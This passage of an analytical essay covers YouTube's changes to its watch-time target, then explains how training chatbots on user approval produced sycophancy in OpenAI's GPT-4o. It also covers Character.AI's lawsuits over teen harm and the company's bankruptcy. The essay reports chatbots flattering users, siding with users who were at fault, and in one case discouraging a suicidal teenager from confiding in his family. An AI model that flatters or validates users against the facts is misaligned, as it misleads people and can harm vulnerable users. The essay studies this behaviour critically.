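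During these years YouTube also tested a limit on its watch time target. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it demoted videos it considered "trashy" or similar to tabloid journalism. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by the third month it was higher than in a group that kept the old ranking. In another experiment, YouTube put more varied recommendations on the home page for over four months. More people watched at least one video a day, and Sigerson and colleagues report that the effect grew over time.

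YouTube also surveyed some viewers about their satisfaction with a video, trained a model to predict everyone else's answers, and used the predictions in its ranking. One version of the survey offered answers from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Most of the options were positive because people tend to give almost everything four or five out of five, which makes an ordinary scale nearly useless for telling a good video from an acceptable one.

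### The demotion of borderline videos in 2019

The argument inside YouTube continued after these additions. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company thought the focus on watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. A spokeswoman replied that YouTube had adopted the target to reduce clickbait. Both could be right, since focusing on watch time could reduce clickbait and still reward such videos.

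Bloomberg reported the same month that employees had earlier proposed that YouTube stop recommending videos that almost broke its hate speech rules, and that managers had rejected such ideas. If the report is right, YouTube was in lock-in for a time, because staff had identified a harm and a workable alternative, much like the one YouTube eventually adopted.

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules or misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples included false miracle cures and claims that the Earth is flat. The company expected the change to affect less than 1% of its videos. That December it said that Americans were spending 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to.

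The 70% drop applies only to viewing that came from these recommendations. If they had accounted for half of the time people spent on borderline videos, total viewing of those videos would have fallen by 35%, assuming nobody switched to finding them another way. Outsiders can't reproduce the 70% figure because YouTube does not publish a list of the videos it classes as borderline.

Outside audits give some support to the view that recommendations were not pushing most people towards extremism after the change. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tracked Americans' browsing in 2020 and found that YouTube rarely recommended extremist channels to people who did not already follow similar ones. Most viewers of extremist channels were subscribers or had followed links from elsewhere. Because the data come from after January 2019, they cannot show whether YouTube had fixed a serious problem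 or had never had one on the scale critics claimed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* cites experiments from 2025 in which a short exposure to one-sided YouTube recommendations had limited effects on polarisation.

The 2019 demotion may have had several causes. The test on "trashy" videos had already suggested that demoting popular but poor material need not reduce watch time for long. But that evidence had been available for at least a year, and employees' proposals had not been enough to bring about the change. In 2017 large advertisers had suspended their spending after newspapers found their ads beside extremist videos, and press criticism of the recommendations grew the following year. The timing suggests that the test made the change acceptable to YouTube, and that pressure from advertisers and the press made it urgent. This is the most plausible reading, but confirming it would require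 YouTube's internal records.

YouTube also planned to revise the target itself. In April 2019 the Los Angeles Times described a new metric called "quality watch time", which the company had not yet finished defining. YouTube used such metrics to decide how to pay staff and build its software, so a new definition could have affected more than a new term in the ranking formula would. But the name suggests that YouTube would still have measured time.

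### The documents on addictive design

The documents that Norring submitted in May 2026 suggest that YouTube's revision was partial. A list of priorities from 2016 includes the line "We aspire to create an app that is … Addictive" and says the app should "compel users to come back more and more often". In 2018, when YouTube was already running satisfaction surveys, an initiative aimed to make YouTube a daily habit, partly by refreshing the feed so that people would visit several times a day.

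Product teams often use "addictive" loosely, to mean that people enjoy something and return to it. But other documents discuss harm more directly. In 2018 an employee wrote that one in five teenagers would qualify as addicted if psychiatrists' criteria applied to watching gaming videos. Another document noted that limiting autoplay at night "could result in sleep savings". A company can demote conspiracy theories without adopting this remedy, which concerns how long people watch, not what they watch.

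Norring chose these extracts to support a call for new laws, and most of the dated documents about habit come from before the 2019 changes, so the extracts are weak evidence of how YouTube ranks videos now. But they show that the company was improving what people watched while still trying to make them return more often.

### Whether the companies changed only what paid

In every case with a published long-term result, the change eventually helped the business or at least did not hurt it. Showing fewer ads on phones helped Google's business. People who received fewer notifications used Facebook more. YouTube's switch to watch time reduced clicks, but watch time was worth more to the company, and demoting trashy videos was not hurting it after three months. The 2019 demotion is the most likely exception, because YouTube did not publish its effect on total watch time or revenue. Even in that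 case, keeping advertisers may have been worth more than the lost viewing.

None of these cases is a clear example of a company permanently giving up money, without outside pressure, because its target harmed people. Such examples may exist without being publicly known, because a company might prefer not to tell shareholders that it had accepted a permanent loss, although it would also have an obvious reason to tell its users.

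The companies did take some risk. Facebook's analysts had only a hunch that use would recover, and YouTube kept its test going when watch time was down by 0.5%. That early loss was larger than the 0.29% fall in time spent under Project Daisy, Instagram's experiment with hiding likes, which Meta declined to launch by default. Zuckerberg's rule for downstream MSI was that a change must not materially reduce the target. If YouTube had applied that rule and judged the result after three weeks, it might have dropped the demotion before seeing its benefit.

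So a company that rejects a safer design as too expensive should be able to show how the cost changes over several months. If the loss fades, better measurement may be enough to change the target. But some harms remain profitable however long a company measures them. In 2023 a Meta employee, quoted by Norring, thought the company could stop optimising teenagers' feeds for engagement "at very little topline cost". Meta was refusing a cheap change if the employee was right, but otherwise a longer experiment would only have given the company a more precise reason to refuse.

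## Chatbots trained on user approval: GPT-4o and Character.AI

Google, Facebook and YouTube revised their targets by changing which ads, notifications or videos people saw. A chatbot writes its own answers, so its maker has to train it to write ones that score well on some measure. If that measure is user approval, the chatbot can learn sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them regardless of the facts. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update and withdrew it within days because it was so sycophantic, but the earlier version it restored was sycophantic too. Character.AI, a much smaller company, kept letting teenagers hold open-ended conversations with invented characters for a year after a bereaved mother sued it.

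### How approval becomes a training signal

A language model first learns from a huge body of text and then from examples of good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage, reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

Nobody could score that many answers by hand, so companies usually train a second system, called a reward model, to predict people's judgements. One common method shows people two answers, A and B, and assumes that

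P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. Equal scores mean that each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point means 73%. The company adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the choices people made, then trains the chatbot to write answers with a high r. The reward model picks up whatever tends to win approval. If people slightly prefer answers that praise them, praise raises the score whether or not they deserve it.

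OpenAI combines several signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weights matter as much as they do in a ranking formula. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and training compares two possible answers (the numbers are invented):

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward signal | 0.8 | 0.6 |
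| Predicted thumbs-up | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total with 20% of the weight on thumbs-up | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Total with 40% of the weight on thumbs-up | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer wins once the thumbs-up signal has more than a third of the weight, even if nobody at the company wants flattery.

### The update of April 2025

OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI concluded that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

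OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the launch. Its automated evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and so did an A/B test on a small number of users. But OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people use the model. These all reflect what users like, and the update had trained the model to be liked, so a good result could show that the training had worked but could not reveal that approval was the wrong thing to train for.

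Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. By April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for Nick Turley, who ran the product. OpenAI tested several candidate updates on users. Users preferred the answers from one that staff called HH, and were more likely to return each day when they had it.

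Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model, HH, "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but even then managers could have learned of the problem by asking.

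OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published rules for its models discouraged the behaviour. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Without one, OpenAI's managers had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's impressions, and they decided to rely on the numbers.

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, 25 April. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

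### New rules for launches

OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed itself to doing so on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' judgement, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said that it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process;
- let volunteers try some models before release;
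- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The first commitment makes sycophancy a guardrail, and a tester's judgement can be enough to stop a launch. This is unusual, because most of the platforms' guardrails covered only what someone had already measured. The weakness is that OpenAI decides for itself when a tester's doubts are serious enough to stop a launch.

OpenAI said it would revise how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not promise to stop training on user feedback. The change should help if users eventually tire of flattery, but otherwise the training will still reward sycophancy.

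The HH launch itself was not a case of lock-in, because OpenAI removed the update in less than a week.

### The version OpenAI went back to

What happened next is harder to excuse. The company replaced HH with a version from late March, known internally as GG:

| 2025 | ChatGPT's default model |
|---|---|
| Late March | GG |
| 25 April | HH |
| 29 April | GG again |
| August | GPT-5 |

OpenAI told users that the restored version, GG, gave "more balanced responses". But Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

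By then the company had other reasons for concern. In March Altman and other leaders had received many strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI had also worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a study that surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more.

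Some OpenAI staff had foreseen the danger much earlier. In 2020 they argued over Replika, an app that used the company's technology to provide artificial friends, and the two companies eventually stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

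Between late April and August, OpenAI therefore met the conditions for lock-in, at least for a time. Its chief executive had acknowledged the fault, and an older version was available, with a known loss of abilities. However, the company was building tests and a replacement, and three months is not long for that work. In the meantime, it could have made the older version the default and offered GG to people who wanted help with code or mathematics.

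### Users in distress and the lawsuits

The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One of the dead was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who talked to ChatGPT about suicide from March 2025 and took his own life in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from confiding in his family. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August, and PolitiFact reports that seven more parties sued in November, with claims including wrongful death and negligence.

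After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and said it was working to make ChatGPT more supportive in a crisis. It later began to search conversations for signs of self-harm, prompt users to take breaks, and send alerts to parents. Altman wrote that "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states" could have serious problems.

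In a sample of conversations, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. Among 800 million weekly users, these small percentages amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

These figures show that OpenAI can look for distress in its users' conversations. Until 2025 its investigators had searched for fraud, foreign propaganda and child abuse, but not for distress. The figures do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because some people develop psychosis whether or not they use a chatbot. They also do not measure the effects of GPT-4o, because OpenAI took the sample after it had released GPT-5, which it had designed to validate users less.

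Outside tests suggest that GPT-5 was an improvement. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the charity Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT researchers found it significantly better in simulated crises, but it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

### The push for more daily users

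When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users did not want the new model, although it was safer. Some called it cold and felt they had lost a friend. After these protests, OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying customers within days. Customer pressure thus helped restore a less safe model, even though it had helped remove the most sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April.

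In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" at OpenAI. He told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax some restrictions. Users could choose a friendlier personality, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations.

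OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company wanted to help users "thrive and reach their goals", and that it tracked whether people returned because this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Zuckerberg and YouTube defended time spent in much the same way. The return rate gives equal weight to someone who uses ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet and someone who returns for hours every day because the chatbot confirms a delusion, but returning is reasonable evidence of usefulness only in the first case.

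OpenAI changed its launch tests, and apparently its training, but kept growth in daily users as a goal for staff. The tests and the goal can coexist if OpenAI doesn't weaken the tests, and there is no public evidence that it has done so to reach the 5%. But a team that needs more daily users has a reason to argue for warmer models, and in each borderline case OpenAI will have to decide whether to keep its promise to block a launch even when the metrics look good.

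OpenAI told developers that their access to GPT-4o would end on February 16, 2026, and ChatGPT users lost the model the same month, according to an item in Ground News' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

### Experiments on why people prefer flattery

The best evidence on users' preferences comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). They first gave 11,587 questions and statements to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. The models endorsed what the user had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. Some questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where forum members had decided that the user behaved badly, the models took the user's side 51% of the time.

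The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel that the Reddit forum had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The changes below compare participants' ratings after sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers:

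| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

People also rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, and said they were 13% more likely to return to the same source with similar questions. Neither a warm tone nor knowing that an AI had written the reply changed their judgement of the quarrel, so a company can't expect to solve the problem with a cooler style or a warning label.

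The choice of comparison probably exaggerates the preference for flattery. Participants saw either endorsement or disapproval, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some may have been rejecting criticism more than seeking flattery. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been correct. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a preprint of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, explains that the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts.

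People who say they would return also may not do so. But OpenAI's A/B test of HH recorded what people did, and its results were in the same direction.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix sycophancy, because the behavior that causes harm also attracts users. HH seems to be a counterexample, since complaints led to its withdrawal within a weekend. This is probably because people reject flattery when they notice it. Participants in the experiments often didn't seem to notice, and described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Competition may therefore remove only the flattery that users notice.

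Users might still learn to distrust a flattering chatbot over time, as Google's users learned to ignore poor ads. Companies would then have a commercial reason to curb the flattery. These experiments could not detect growing distrust, because each participant had only one conversation or read only one reply. A company could test for it by giving some users a less agreeable model for a year and comparing them with users of the standard model.

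The sycophancy rates in this research come from models of GPT-4o's generation, which is no longer current, so they can't show how much chatbots in late 2026 flatter their users. The experiments on people should remain relevant longer, because people's liking for agreement does not depend on which model agrees with them.

### Engagement as Character.AI's product

People may use ChatGPT just to get an answer, but Character.AI offered conversation for its own sake. Its users chatted with characters based on celebrities or fiction, or made their own, and in late 2025 they spent an average of 70 to 80 minutes a day on the service. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021, and investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023.

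The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Character.AI put engagement above children's well-being, and that its founders knew the risks because they had worked on a similar chatbot at Google, which refused to release it over safety concerns. Shazeer, a co-founder, said in 2023 that large companies worried about products "that can say anything", and that a start-up could move faster. He wanted to "launch as fast as we can". These remarks show that he accepted more risk than Google did, but not that he expected children to be harmed.

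Long conversations were also expensive. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that 404 Media reported from a court declaration by Colin Adams, Character.AI's last chief executive. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. With about 20 million monthly users, it spent about 50 cents per user on computing each month and took in at most about 27 cents.

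At first, most of Character.AI's revenue came from subscriptions, which started at about $8 a month. At that price, the $2.8 million in subscriptions from its best month represents at most 350,000 subscribers, or fewer than one user in fifty. Subscribers pay nothing more for an extra hour of chat, so that hour costs the company money. In mid-2025, after months of facing lawsuits over its effects on teenagers, the company introduced advertising, which gave it a new reason to keep people talking because longer sessions can show more ads.

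### The lawsuits and the ban on chats for minors

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, alleging that it was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families accused the company of giving their children sexual content or encouraging self-harm and violence. Among other changes, the company added messages directing users to mental health resources. It agreed in early 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report reprinted by Egypt Independent.

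On 29 October 2025, a year after Garcia's suit, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit those chats to two hours a day, then gradually reduce the limit. Fortune (2025) reports that the company attributed the change at least partly to regulators' questions, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) also points to lawmakers and the lawsuits. Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, called the change "a very bold step" (quoted in *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*).

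Character.AI's decision to withdraw its main product from users under 18 was bold by the standards of this industry. Meta and TikTok gave teenagers reminders and time limits, and the New Mexico judge barred Meta's chatbots only from romantic or sexualised conversations with minors. Character.AI could probably afford the change, since fewer than 10% of its users said they were under 18, although many teenagers may have lied about their age.

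Kentucky sued anyway in January 2026, arguing that children could get around the ban with a false birth date and that a replacement feature called Stories still let them set up violent or explicitly romantic scenes. The company had announced a system for checking ages, so the dispute is partly about how well it worked.

It is uncertain whether Character.AI was in lock-in before the ban. A workable alternative existed, since the company later adopted it. But the claims in a lawsuit are only allegations, and there is much less public evidence of what the company's staff had found than there is for Meta or OpenAI. Because those five cases were settled, no jury examined the company's files in them.

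### Bankruptcy and a new owner

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would wind the service down if it found no suitable buyer. Its legal troubles contributed to the failure, but by the company's own account the business was unsustainable even without them (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). In August it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month, after cutting staff and moving to cheaper models.

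At an auction in early December, a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won Character.AI's app, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million, of which $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The two bids total about a twentieth of the company's value in 2023. The bankruptcy court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

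*Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the winning bidder for Character.AI is backed by Octave Advisors, an investment firm whose identity Character.AI had tried to keep secret. State attorneys general have mainly fought over the users' data. Forty-two of them objected to the sale because the company holds intimate conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. In November, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reported that a draft contract left out all nine conditions the states had requested. The company now says that under the terms of the sale, the buyer will not receive minors' accounts or data.

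Liability therefore changed who could use the chatbots, and it may have hastened a change of owner. There is no public sign that it changed what the company trained the chatbots to do for adults, who can also become dependent or delusional. The threat of damages is also weaker against a company this small. Character.AI reported assets of $50 million to $100 million, and once likely damages exceed what a company owns, larger damages give it no further reason to be careful.

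American bankruptcy law lets a court transfer a business free of many claims against the old owner. If the judge does so here, Smirks and Pangs will get the models and the adult users without paying for past harm, though it will be liable for any new harm. It has promised to maintain "high safety and privacy standards". It also has to make the service profitable, and the service was recently losing more than $8 million a month. Apart from cutting costs, the obvious way to do that is to earn more from the remaining adults, through subscriptions, purchases or longer conversations with more advertising.
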